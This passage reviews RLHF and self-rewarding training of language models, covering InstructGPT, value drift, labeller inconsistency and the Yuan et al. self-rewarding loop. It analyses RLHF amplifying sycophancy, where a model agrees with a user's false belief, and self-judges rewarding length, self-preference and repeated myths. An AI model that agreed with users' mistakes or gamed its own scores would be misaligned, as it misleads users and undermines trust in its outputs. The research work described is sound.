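Contractors who judged answers to new prompts rated the models trained with reinforcement learning highest, then the SFT model, then GPT-3 with a carefully designed prompt, and plain GPT-3 lowest. At the largest size, 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, to the SFT model 73% of the time, and to the prompted GPT-3 71% of the time. By that comparison, a good prompt gave GPT-3 much of the improvement that the SFT model got from training on 13,000 demonstrations. The contractors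 even preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the full-size GPT-3.

During SFT, predicting demonstrations also conflicted with pleasing readers. After one pass through the demonstrations, the models started to get worse at predicting new ones. But people rated their answers more highly when training continued, so the team trained for 16 passes. Reinforcement learning avoids this conflict by training on an estimate of readers' judgement.

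More demonstrations would not necessarily have helped, because the kind of prompt mattered too. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Both models did slightly worse than the SFT model, and InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78% of the time and the T0 model 79% of the time. The team suggests that the public collections favoured tasks with easily checked answers, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming.

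Human feedback improved more than overall preference ratings. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it did no better on two tests of social bias.

Human feedback also lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced it by mixing unlabelled human writing from pretraining into the reinforcement learning, so that the policy also learned to predict that text. The contractors liked the answers about as much as before.

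Most of the judges in these comparisons came from the team that had labelled the training data. A group of contractors who had labelled none of it preferred InstructGPT about as often. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted other contractors' choices 70% of the time, compared with 72% for the contractors they were trained on. This suggests that InstructGPT had learned more than the quirks of individual labellers. But the new group came from the same hiring companies, and Ouyang and colleagues claim only to have aligned the model with a particular set of people.

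### Whether post-training creates or selects

In the frog table, preference training looks like selection from what the model could already do. The superficial alignment hypothesis extends this idea to all of post-training. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023, after turning a base model into a good instruction follower with just 1,000 examples. They claimed that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's "knowledge and capabilities".

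SFT and RLHF change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, which is why they can cause regressions like those in InstructGPT. People sometimes describe RLHF as a safety filter on top of a neutral model, a description that Lin (2026) argues is wrong in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. A separate filter that blocks certain outputs can be switched off without affecting the model, but preference training cannot, even if its effects are superficial.

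The hypothesis is also hard to test, because "knowledge" and "capabilities" could mean many things. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with something measurable. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it:

$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\text{length}(P): \text{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}$$

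Here T is the task and δ is the required score. A program that solves school maths problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it would have to understand English as well as do arithmetic, but one that can call a pretrained model might be short. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model makes many complex tasks simple.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones that worked. Some contained a compressed prompt, some contained compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them, and others contained a small set of extra weights. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the base version of Olmo 3 32B to 72% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. None of the base models in the study scored above 30% without help. A program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard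 measure of translation quality. These programs are tiny compared with the terabytes of data used in pretraining.

Critics of the hypothesis, including Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025), point out that performance on many tasks keeps rising with more post-training. They argue that if the model already had the ability, a few examples should be enough to reach its limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond by making the required score part of the definition of a task's complexity. A task can be simple at 72% and very complex at 95%, so both sides can be right about the same model.

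This answer settles the dispute partly by weakening the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately do not say how short a program must be to count as superficial, or how high a score it must reach, so hardly any result could refute them. Some of their results also support the critics. Before post-training, SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed a 6.2-gigabyte program to reach its best GSM8K score. That is about the size of the model, so the program was in effect a new model. Even then it scored 58%, compared with 83% after the developers' full post-training, though that post-training included GSM8K's training data, which may explain part of the gap.

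After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes strong performance much easier to reach. That seems right for these tasks, but it tells us less about how many human labels a developer needs, because they measured only the finished program, not the work of finding it. Someone may have had to compare thousands of answers to find the right one-line instruction. Their tasks, which were maths, translation and following instructions, also didn't test what a model treats as desirable.

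### Which stage sets a model's expressed values

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' stances on contested topics throughout post-training. They wrote 550 questions on 11 topics, based on what PRISM's participants had asked chatbots. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At regular points in training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

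They started from base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters and applied SFT with one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant answers were neutral. Alpaca contains machine-written instructions and answers, and 67% of its relevant answers were supportive. The models took on the stance of whichever dataset they were trained on, although neither was meant to teach values. With WildChat, the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, that probability hardly changed, while the probability of a supportive answer rose by 15 points.

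Preference training came next, using PPO, DPO or SimPO, a variant with no reference model. The two preference datasets were HH-RLHF, labeled by people, and UltraFeedback, labeled by a language model. Bhatia and colleagues describe the resulting changes as minimal, which is fair for some of them. But with UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 points and PPO raised it by 20. Both increases are larger than the 15-point change on immigration that Bhatia and colleagues credit to SFT with Alpaca.

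The researchers think preference training has a smaller effect because the two answers in a typical pair express much the same values. The answers differ in length, tone or writing style, so a preference for one reveals little about views on immigration. To test this, the researchers had another model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained on these pairs twice, once with the supporting answers marked as better and once with the opposing ones.

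With the clearer pairs, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points when support was the preferred stance. When the labels favoured opposition, which the model had rarely expressed after SFT, DPO moved it only partway towards that stance. SimPO moved the model less, and PPO hardly moved it at all. PPO moved it further when the researchers lowered β, so the penalty had probably held it back. For DPO, they report that smaller values of β kept the policy closer to the reference model, which is the opposite of what the formula for the best policy predicts. One possible reason is that β also scales each DPO update, so with a small β, training may have ended well before the policy reached that optimum.

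The order in which the effects appeared therefore depends partly on what public datasets contain. SFT set the stance because its examples expressed one, and preference training could change it when the labels clearly distinguished one stance from another. The pattern may not be limited to political topics, since Bhatia and colleagues mention a 2026 post in which Engels and others found that SFT also drives the safety properties of Google's Gemini. The experiment did not cover pretraining, but Tice and colleagues found that some effects of pretraining data lasted through SFT and DPO.

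A fine-tuned seed model that has never been through RLHF can therefore have strong leanings, and some of them may come from human feedback on another model. WildChat's neutral answers are an example, since they came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained with human feedback. The first self-rewarding seed learned from human-written answers instead, but it would still have picked up any stances in them.

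### When feedback rewards agreement

Suppose a user writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The reference model corrects the user plainly with probability 0.6, praises the question and then corrects the user with probability 0.3, and agrees with probability 0.1. Agreeing with a user's false belief is a form of sycophancy. If the reward model gives these three answers rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the numbers are the same as in the frog table. The model agrees 10% of the time before RLHF, and after RLHF it agrees 34% of the time at β = 1 and 66% at β = 0.5.

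Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Let p be the reference model's probability of agreeing with a false belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the answers that agree, and m₀ the average over those that correct the user. The ideal RLHF policy changes the rate of agreement by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

Everything here except m₁ − m₀ is positive, or zero if the reference model always agrees or always corrects. So RLHF increases sycophancy on a prompt exactly when agreeing answers have a larger average weight than correcting ones, and reduces it when they have a smaller one. If the reference model almost never agrees with a particular mistake, p(1 − p) is close to zero and there is usually little sycophancy to amplify.

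When the penalty is strong, the comparison depends on which group has the higher average reward. A weak penalty makes the exponential much steeper, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh a higher average for the corrections. A reward model that prefers the truth on average could therefore still produce a sycophantic policy if the developer optimizes hard enough.

The difference in reward comes from the labels, specifically those comparing an agreeing answer with a correcting one. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer, then average these across pairs. If people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing answers earn a higher reward on average exactly when the average log-odds is positive.

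The reward can favour a different kind of answer from the one that usually wins. Suppose ten equally likely agreeing answers are each compared with the same correction. Nine of them win 60% of the time, for log-odds of about 0.41 each, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time, for log-odds of −4.6. Agreement wins most of the comparisons, but its average log-odds are slightly below zero, so the reward favours correction.

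Labellers might favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, even when they know the user is wrong, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared mistakes matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. They predict that using separate labellers would reduce sycophancy, but have not tested this.

Researchers have tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and either added a mistaken suggestion from the user or had the user challenge a correct answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. On the rest, the corrections scored higher, so amplified sycophancy is common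 but not inevitable.

The researchers then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Generating more answers made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less likely on the others. This result is nearly guaranteed mathematically, since the researchers used reward scores both to sort the prompts and to pick the answers. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than its SFT version, which is more direct evidence about RLHF itself.

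Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops RLHF from increasing agreement is β log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the Sydney example at β = 1, it is about 1.55 points. With this penalty, agreement returns to 10%, while the plain correction falls to 38% and the correction with praise rises to 52%, so the model still learns from the rest of the feedback. Among policies that do not increase agreement, the one trained with the smallest penalty is closest to the ordinary RLHF result.

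The correction leaves the reference model's own sycophancy in place, and it depends on reliably detecting when the user is wrong and the answer agrees with them. Shapira and colleagues expect any real detector to make mistakes that the policy could learn to exploit. They have not trained a model with their correction, but they cite earlier work that selected one answer from several and found that penalizing agreement reduced sycophancy. They also think their analysis supports using feedback from written rules or other models, but this helps only if the rules or models do not share the labellers' bias.

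### Whether labels record real preferences

The analysis of sycophancy assumes that labellers have preferences, even if some are unwelcome, but *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions that assumption. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. People also construct preferences on the spot, so changing "90% survival" to "10% mortality" can change their choice. Labellers may also interpret the same question differently. One might take "helpful" to mean informative, and another might take it to mean comforting.

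The researchers looked for these problems in two datasets by finding cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, one person gave an identical exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, one person gave 100 to a request for help with disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another request that was worded differently but meant much the same.

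Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 inconsistent ratings of identical PRISM answers by likely cause. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference, 14 reflected a preference made up on the spot, 4 came from confusion about the task, and 1 looked like a real opinion that had not yet settled. The researchers had selected these ratings for being inconsistent, so the proportions do not show that most labels are meaningless. When people in PluriHarms rated prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 71% of the pairs were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

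Under the Bradley-Terry model, random labeling errors shrink the learned reward gap between two answers, but with enough labels they don't reverse it. Suppose people with a real preference would choose the better answer 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2, but 30% of the labels are coin flips. The better answer then wins 77% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of about 1.2. This smaller gap changes the policy less, much as raising β would.

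Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labelling errors lean in one direction and so do not average out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the labellers gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent labellers changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who gives every labeller equal weight could therefore end up with a more permissive model.

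The consistent labellers were not necessarily right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the relationship may come from the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether removing inconsistent labellers would improve a reward model. They also accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences.

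Inattention could explain some of the results, but Ghafouri and colleagues report inconsistencies even among people who passed attention checks. Demographics, ideology and personality explained almost none of the differences between labellers, so a developer could not use them to screen out unreliable labellers when hiring. The researchers agree that a better statistical model, one that allows for each labeller's habits, would help with some errors. But a label from someone with no opinion is best thrown away, while a label from someone whose opinion depends on the wording might become useful with a better question. They suggest asking labellers to repeat a small sample of items, which would cost little and show which kinds of question produce stable answers.

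Consistent bias in human labels matters more to a self-rewarding loop than random error does. Yuan and colleagues used human rankings to filter the judging examples for their seed model. If the people who ranked the answers tended to prefer agreeable ones, the filter would have tended to keep evaluations with the same preference. The later rounds added no new human labels to correct this.

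## How self-rewarding training works and which human inputs it replaces

Yuan and colleagues looked for an alternative to RLHF because they thought human judgement limits how good the training signal can be, and because the reward model stops learning before the policy starts training. Their loop drops the separate reward model and has the policy grade its own answers, in the hope that a model that gets better at answering will also get better at grading.

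### The human ceiling and the frozen reward model

When people cannot tell which of two answers is better, their labels contain no information about which one is, so a policy trained on those labels with RLHF cannot learn the difference. Yuan and colleagues conclude that an agent that outperforms people would need feedback better than people can give.

Labellers' skill at judging, rather than writing, sets this ceiling. Someone who can't write a good sonnet may still recognize one, so preference training can take a model beyond what its labellers could have written. Yuan and colleagues contrast their loop with SPIN, another method of the time, which always treats a human-written answer as the better one in a pair and so can't improve a model that already writes as well as people do.

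The reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) make a stronger version of the argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. An expert who rates a cake recipe is guessing how the cake will turn out. Silver and Sutton think that training on such guesses usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the model cannot discover strategies that the raters undervalue. They would instead use grounded rewards, which measure what happens after the model acts. A tutoring model's reward could come from exam results, and a recipe-writing model's from someone who has eaten the cake. People still provide some of these rewards, but only after they have seen the result.

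A self-rewarding model also grades its answers without observing their results in the world. Silver and Sutton warn that an agent without grounding becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge", and their reasoning seems to apply here because the model's judgement comes from human text and human rankings. If human judgement does limit what a model can learn, self-judging alone probably does not remove that limit.

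Self-judging could still help below the ceiling. A base model may be able to judge better than it does after training on a few thousand labels, as the experiments with internal coherence maximization suggested. Yuan and colleagues make a modest claim of this kind alongside their ambitious one. They hope to get a better judge than the original human-written data alone could have produced, and they expect improvement to level off in practice. Their experiment can test only the modest claim. It scores the judge by its agreement with human rankings, so a judge that was better than people would lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

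The second complaint is that the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes. In InstructGPT, the developers finished the reward model before reinforcement learning began. As the policy's answers become less like the ones people compared, the reward model cannot learn to tell the new answers apart. Constitutional AI, in which a model gives the feedback according to written principles, also trains the policy against a fixed reward model. Yuan and colleagues instead treat judging as one more instruction for the policy to follow. Since the same weights are used for both, training the model to follow instructions better might also make it a better judge.

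Mistakes might carry over as well, and a judge that keeps updating can amplify errors that a frozen one would only repeat. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) corrupted the scores that Llama 3.1 8B gave its own answers to safety questions until they matched GPT-5's verdicts only 72% of the time. They then compared two training runs with the same first round. By the third round, answer quality had fallen a further 12.8 percentage points when the updated model kept judging itself, and 0.1 points when the researchers froze the judge.

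Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared a model that judges its own answers with one judged by a fixed reward model. They fine-tuned the base version of Mistral 7B on public instruction data and 2,000 judging examples, then ran three rounds of training with each judge. When the model judged itself, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval ended at 10.7%, almost exactly where it began. With a fixed public reward model as the judge, the win rate rose from 10.2% to 15.9%. The fixed reward model was strong and had been trained on outside preference data, whereas the Mistral model's own judgements were only about 50% accurate on RewardBench. The comparison therefore shows that a good frozen judge can be more useful than a poor one that is free to improve, but not that freezing a judge is harmless.

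### From the base model to the third iteration

Yuan and colleagues label their models M0 to M3. M0 is the base version of Llama 2 70B, M1 is the seed model fine-tuned from it, and the self-rewarding rounds produce M2 and M3. The paper counts three iterations, but the first is the supervised fine-tuning that produces M1, so the model trained on its own scores only twice.

Llama 2-Chat 70B, the assistant that Meta made from the same base model with RLHF, wrote the new prompts that each round needs. For each new prompt, the team gave it eight examples, six from the human-written Open Assistant data and two from prompts a model had already generated, and it wrote a similar one. Filters removed prompts that were too similar to earlier ones, contained certain keywords or were an unsuitable length. The team prepared this pool in advance to save time. In a check on 30 cases, M1, M2 and M3 could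 all write new prompts themselves, though M2 and M3 tended to go on to answer them.

The current model then writes four answers to each prompt, choosing words with enough randomness that the answers differ. To grade an answer, the same model receives the prompt, the answer and the five-point scoring instructions, writes a justification of up to 100 words, and ends with a score. Because an answer's score can vary between attempts, the model grades each answer three times and the team averages the scores.

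The answers with the highest and lowest average scores become a preference pair, unless the two averages are equal. DPO on the first round's 3,964 pairs turned M1 into M2, and DPO on the second round's 6,942 pairs turned M2 into M3.

The low-scoring answers mattered. The team also tried a simpler version that added only answers with a perfect five to the supervised fine-tuning data. Even with 11,254 of these, the resulting model won 29% of comparisons against a model fine-tuned on the human-written answers alone, and lost 30%. The model apparently learned little from more of its own top-scoring answers without lower-scoring ones for comparison.

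"Self-rewarding" can also refer to quite different scores. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), for example, presents a theory in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it, with no scoring instructions.

### One prompt through a round

Suppose the prompt is "How do I stop my basil plant from dying indoors?" The answers and scores below are invented.

| Answer from M1 | Three scores | Average | What happens to it |
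|---|---|---|---|
| Covers light, water and pruning, with a reason for each | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 | Preferred answer in the pair |
| Gives the same advice at twice the length | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | Unused |
| Says only to water the plant every day | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 | Unused |
| Explains how to grow basil outdoors | 2, 2, 3 | 2.33 | Rejected answer in the pair |

DPO uses only which of the two answers scored higher. The preferred answer here is ahead by two points, but it would count the same if it were ahead by a third of a point, a gap that just one of the three evaluations could create.

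The reference model is usually the model that enters the round. Assuming so here, the policy starts out identical to it. Neither answer's probability has changed yet, so the DPO loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The logarithms of these two ratios, 2 and 1/2, differ by 1.39. The team set β to 0.1, which reduces the difference to 0.14, so the loss falls only to 0.63.

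With such a small β, the policy has to change a lot to fit the labels. For the implied reward gap to reach two points, the logarithms must differ by 20, so the preferred answer must become nearly 500 million times more likely relative to the rejected one. The change per token can still be small, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If both answers are 200 tokens long, each token of the preferred answer only has to become 5% more likely and each token of the rejected answer 5% less likely.

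After thousands of such pairs, M2 is more likely to give organized, relevant advice. It then writes and grades its own answers for the next round. Nobody checks the advice during this process. If M1 had incorrectly learned that basil needs water every day, it might have put that advice in all four answers and given them all high marks, and M2 would have learned nothing about watering from the pair.

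### The human input behind the loop

People wrote the 3,200 demonstrations, which came from the opening exchanges of English conversations in Open Assistant. They contributed less directly to the 1,630 judging examples. A model wrote the evaluations, and the team used human rankings to decide which ones to keep. The model gave so many fours, its most common score, that the team then discarded some of those evaluations.

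The loop can run without the judging examples, though not well. When the team started from a model fine-tuned only on the demonstrations, it did not always score in the required format, and the scores it did give tended to be four. Most prompts therefore produced no usable pair. The same number of prompts produced 541 pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. The models still improved on their starting point, but they performed much worse than M2 and M3, and the gap widened in the second round. The human-filtered examples seem to have helped partly by teaching the model to use the whole scale.

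People also wrote the scoring instructions, which raised the model's agreement with human rankings from 26.6% to 65.1% when they replaced an older prompt. With the older prompt, the model's scores were negatively correlated with the human rankings. That prompt described five grades of quality and asked the model to choose one. The new prompt adds a point for each condition an answer meets, and Yuan and colleagues think this helped the model break the judgement into parts.

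An answer earns one point for being relevant, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering the basic question usefully. The fourth requires a well-organized answer "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", and the fifth requires expert, engaging writing with nothing extraneous. No point is explicitly for being true or harmless, so a confident, tidy answer with a mistake could score five unless the judge treated accuracy as part of usefulness or expertise.

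Two assistants trained with human feedback, Llama 2-Chat and Claude 2, were also used. Llama 2-Chat, which was trained with more than a million human annotations, wrote the prompts but none of the answers or scores, so it mostly influenced which questions came up. Claude 2 had a more direct influence, because its comparisons of successive checkpoints helped decide when to stop DPO training.

The table sets each component of RLHF beside what took its place.

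| RLHF component | Replacement in the self-rewarding loop | What stays human |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning | None | 3,200 written answers, selected by human rank |
| Prompts for later training | Prompts written by Llama 2-Chat | The human-written examples it imitated, and the annotations used to train it |
| Comparisons of the model's answers | The model's own scores for four answers, with the best and worst paired | The rankings that filtered 1,630 judging examples |
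| Separate reward model | The policy, prompted to act as a judge | The five-point scoring instructions |
| Reinforcement learning against the reward model | DPO on the new pairs, repeated each round | The researchers' choice of β, sample sizes and number of rounds |
| Checks on when to stop | Comparisons by Claude 2 | The human feedback used to train Claude 2 |

Self-rewarding training mainly reduces the number of comparisons people have to make. Across the two rounds, the model labelled 10,906 pairs that people would otherwise have had to judge, and the team could have produced more using only additional computing time.

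### What the experiment found

Yuan and colleagues published their results in January 2024. The systems they compared against are long out of date, but the results are still the main evidence for the original method. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scored each model's answers to a set of multi-turn questions out of 10. The "SFT only" model was trained on the demonstrations without the judging examples.

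| Measure | SFT only | M1 (seed) | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | not reported | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval | not reported | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Pairs ordered as people ordered them | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Rank correlation with human rankings | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| MT-Bench: maths, code and reasoning | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
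| MT-Bench: other categories | 8.60 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K school maths problems | 50.7% | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The win rate doubled over the two rounds. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, M2 beat M1 55.5% of the time and lost 11.7%, with the rest ties, and M3 beat M2 47.7% of the time and lost 12.5%. Training the seed to judge did not make it a worse assistant, since M1 and the SFT-only model performed almost equally well.

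The most interesting comparison for reducing human labeling is with Llama 2-Chat, which scored 13.87% on AlpacaEval. M2 and M3 both beat it, even though it came from the same base model and had far more human annotation. But Llama 2-Chat also generated the prompts used to train them. Meta had also trained it with a reward model dedicated to safety, which counts for little on the benchmark.

The growth in answer length is a more serious problem. M3's answers were more than twice as long as M1's, and model judges are known to favour longer answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. Later models also did better in a blind test in which three of the researchers compared answers to 50 prompts. This is some reassurance, but human judges can also favour longer answers, and these three had designed the method.

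Zhou and colleagues repeated the recipe with Mistral's own instruction-tuned assistant as the seed, and their results suggest how large the effect of length might be. Over three rounds, the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, while average answer length rose from 1,549 to 2,871. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round, then fell to 24.0% by the third, so adjusting for length removed almost all of the apparent improvement. This model was much smaller than Llama 2 70B, so the original gains may have been more genuine, but Yuan and colleagues did not report a length-adjusted figure.

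When the model judged answers, its agreement with human rankings rose by 13.6 percentage points after the team added the human-filtered examples, before any self-rewarding, and by only 3 points over the next two rounds. The test set had 541 examples, with an average of 2.85 ranked answers per prompt. If each example is one scored answer, that is around 190 prompts and perhaps 500 or 600 pairs, so each round's gain amounts to about ten pairs or fewer and could easily be chance.

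Rank correlation, by contrast, rose by about 0.03 with the judging examples and by 0.07 over the two rounds, so by that measure most of the improvement came from self-rewarding. Yuan and colleagues do not discuss this difference between the measures. They suggest that the model, which received no new judging examples in those rounds, judged better simply because it had become better at following instructions. The evidence is consistent with a small real improvement but only weakly supports the "virtuous circle" they describe.

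The answers in this test came from Open Assistant, so they were also human-written. In the loop, the judge has to tell apart four answers from a single model, which are probably more alike and may share the same mistakes. Agreement on human-written answers is weak evidence of how well the judge does this. Later researchers have tried to check and repair the judge on the model's own answers.

Mathematics improved least. Its AlpacaEval win rate did not rise, and the MT-Bench gains in maths, code and reasoning were small. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the Open Assistant prompts, few of which call for reasoning. The scoring instructions may also be partly responsible, since they give one mark to the whole answer, and a solution can be clear and complete except for one wrong step. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) keeps the same sequence of models but has them judge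 and train on individual steps.

On GSM8K, the score fell by 2.6 percentage points between M1 and M3. Yuan and colleagues describe performance on standard benchmarks as roughly maintained, which is true of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but generous for some of the others. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall. These declines are similar to the alignment tax in InstructGPT. The team points out that several of the tests, including ARC-Challenge, check the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, and the loop does not train for that. But scores also fell on GSM8K and Natural Questions, which do not work that way.

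### What the experiment left open

Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary. They ran three iterations, counting the one that made the seed, with one base model and one source of human data. They do not know how many more rounds would help, or whether the model would eventually learn to exploit its own scoring.

Weston, one of the researchers on the original experiment, has since become warier of taking people out of AI development. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) describe model judges as a standard part of building frontier models, but they still list making a model's judgements of itself reliable, and making sure those judgements reflect the right values, as open problems. They argue against trying to remove people from AI development as quickly as possible, and would rather build systems that do research together with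 people because they think this would be faster and safer.

The original experiment did not test safety, but Yuan and colleagues suggested that as a model improves at judging, it might also catch more unsafe answers if it were instructed to score for safety. When Zhu and colleagues ran the loop on safety questions with uncorrupted scores, three of their four models improved, as graded by GPT-5. The smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds.

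## Keeping the model's own judging accurate over rounds

A self-rewarding model can amplify its judging mistakes from round to round, so researchers have tried several ways to keep the judge accurate without adding human labels.

### How a self-judge goes wrong

A model judge can fail by giving nearly every answer the same high score. *IPO* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested the original experiment's five-point scoring on eight small assistants, using the answer pairs in RewardBench. Llama 3 8B scored the better answer higher in only 32% of pairs, and Mistral 7B in 17%. Random guessing would do better, but the models often gave both answers the same score, which did not count as correct.

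The same models could tell many of these answers apart when the researchers simply asked whether an answer was acceptable and measured the probability the model assigned to the word "Yes". Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose to 69% and Mistral 7B's to 78%. In one example, a correct Fibonacci function got a probability of 0.67, and a version with one faulty line got 0.35. The question's wording still mattered, because Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 78% to 58% when the researchers used questions meant for other kinds of task.

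A judge that gives the answers different scores may be scoring them by length. If longer answers tend to score higher, the preferred answer in each pair is usually the longer one, and DPO makes long answers more probable. The next round's candidates are then longer, and the judge again favours the longest. This may be why the answers in the original experiment more than doubled in length over two rounds.

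Model judges also tend to favour text that resembles their own, a bias known as self-preference. When a judge compares two companies' assistants, this bias gives its own company's model an unfair advantage. In a self-rewarding loop, every candidate comes from the same model, so the bias can only favour the candidates most typical of that model, which would make the answers more alike over several rounds. The original scoring instructions may encourage this by awarding a point partly for sounding like an AI assistant. None of the methods below measures self-preference separately, so it is hard to know how much it matters.

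Factual mistakes are harder to remove because the same model writes and judges the answers. Suppose someone asks the seed model how long to wait before reporting a missing person, and 70% of its answers repeat the myth that the police require a 24-hour wait. As a judge, it gives those answers a 4 and the correct advice, to call immediately, a 3. The table shows the share of answers that would repeat the myth after each round, using the formula for the ideal RLHF policy with β = 1 and a new reference model each round. The second row shows the shares if the judge reversed those two scores.

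| | Seed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge believes the myth | 70% | 86% | 95% | 98% |
| Judge knows the correct answer | 70% | 46% | 24% | 10% |

Grading each answer several times would not help, because the judge would make the same mistake each time. Even switching to a better judge might come too late. At the start of the third round, there would be about an 80% chance that all four sampled answers repeat the myth, which would leave the new judge no correct answer to prefer.

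### Training the judge on its own judgements

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the model scores answers and also compares pairs of its own written evaluations, picking the one that applies the scoring instructions more accurately. DPO then trains the model on these ranked pairs of evaluations along with the usual pairs of answers.

In each round, the model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and evaluates every answer 11 times. For each prompt, the researchers take the answer whose scores vary most, since the model's judgment is least certain there. The model then compares that answer's evaluations two at a time, in both orders, because model judges often favour whichever text comes first. The researchers convert the results into Elo scores, as used in chess rankings, and pair the top evaluation with the bottom one. They discard pairs in which the preferred evaluation is too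 long.

This process may make the judge apply its instructions more carefully, but it gives the judge no new facts. If two evaluations both accept the 24-hour myth, the model can only choose the one whose reasoning is otherwise better.

To control length, the team also changed the loop to treat scores near the top as equal and choose the shortest of those answers. A setting called ρ determines how close the scores must be, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst. In the basil example from the previous section, suppose the longer of the two good answers had scored 4.33, the shorter 4.00 and the worst answer 2.33. With ρ at 0.2, any score within 0.4 points of the top counts as equal, so the shorter answer is chosen. The longest of the lowest-scoring answers is rejected. The researchers changed ρ between rounds, so this control still needed human adjustment.

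The seed was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The researchers fine-tuned it on the original experiment's judging examples, then ran four rounds. For comparison, they also ran ordinary self-rewarding with the same kind of length control.

The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates and the judge's agreement with the human rankings of Open Assistant answers.

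| | Before round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
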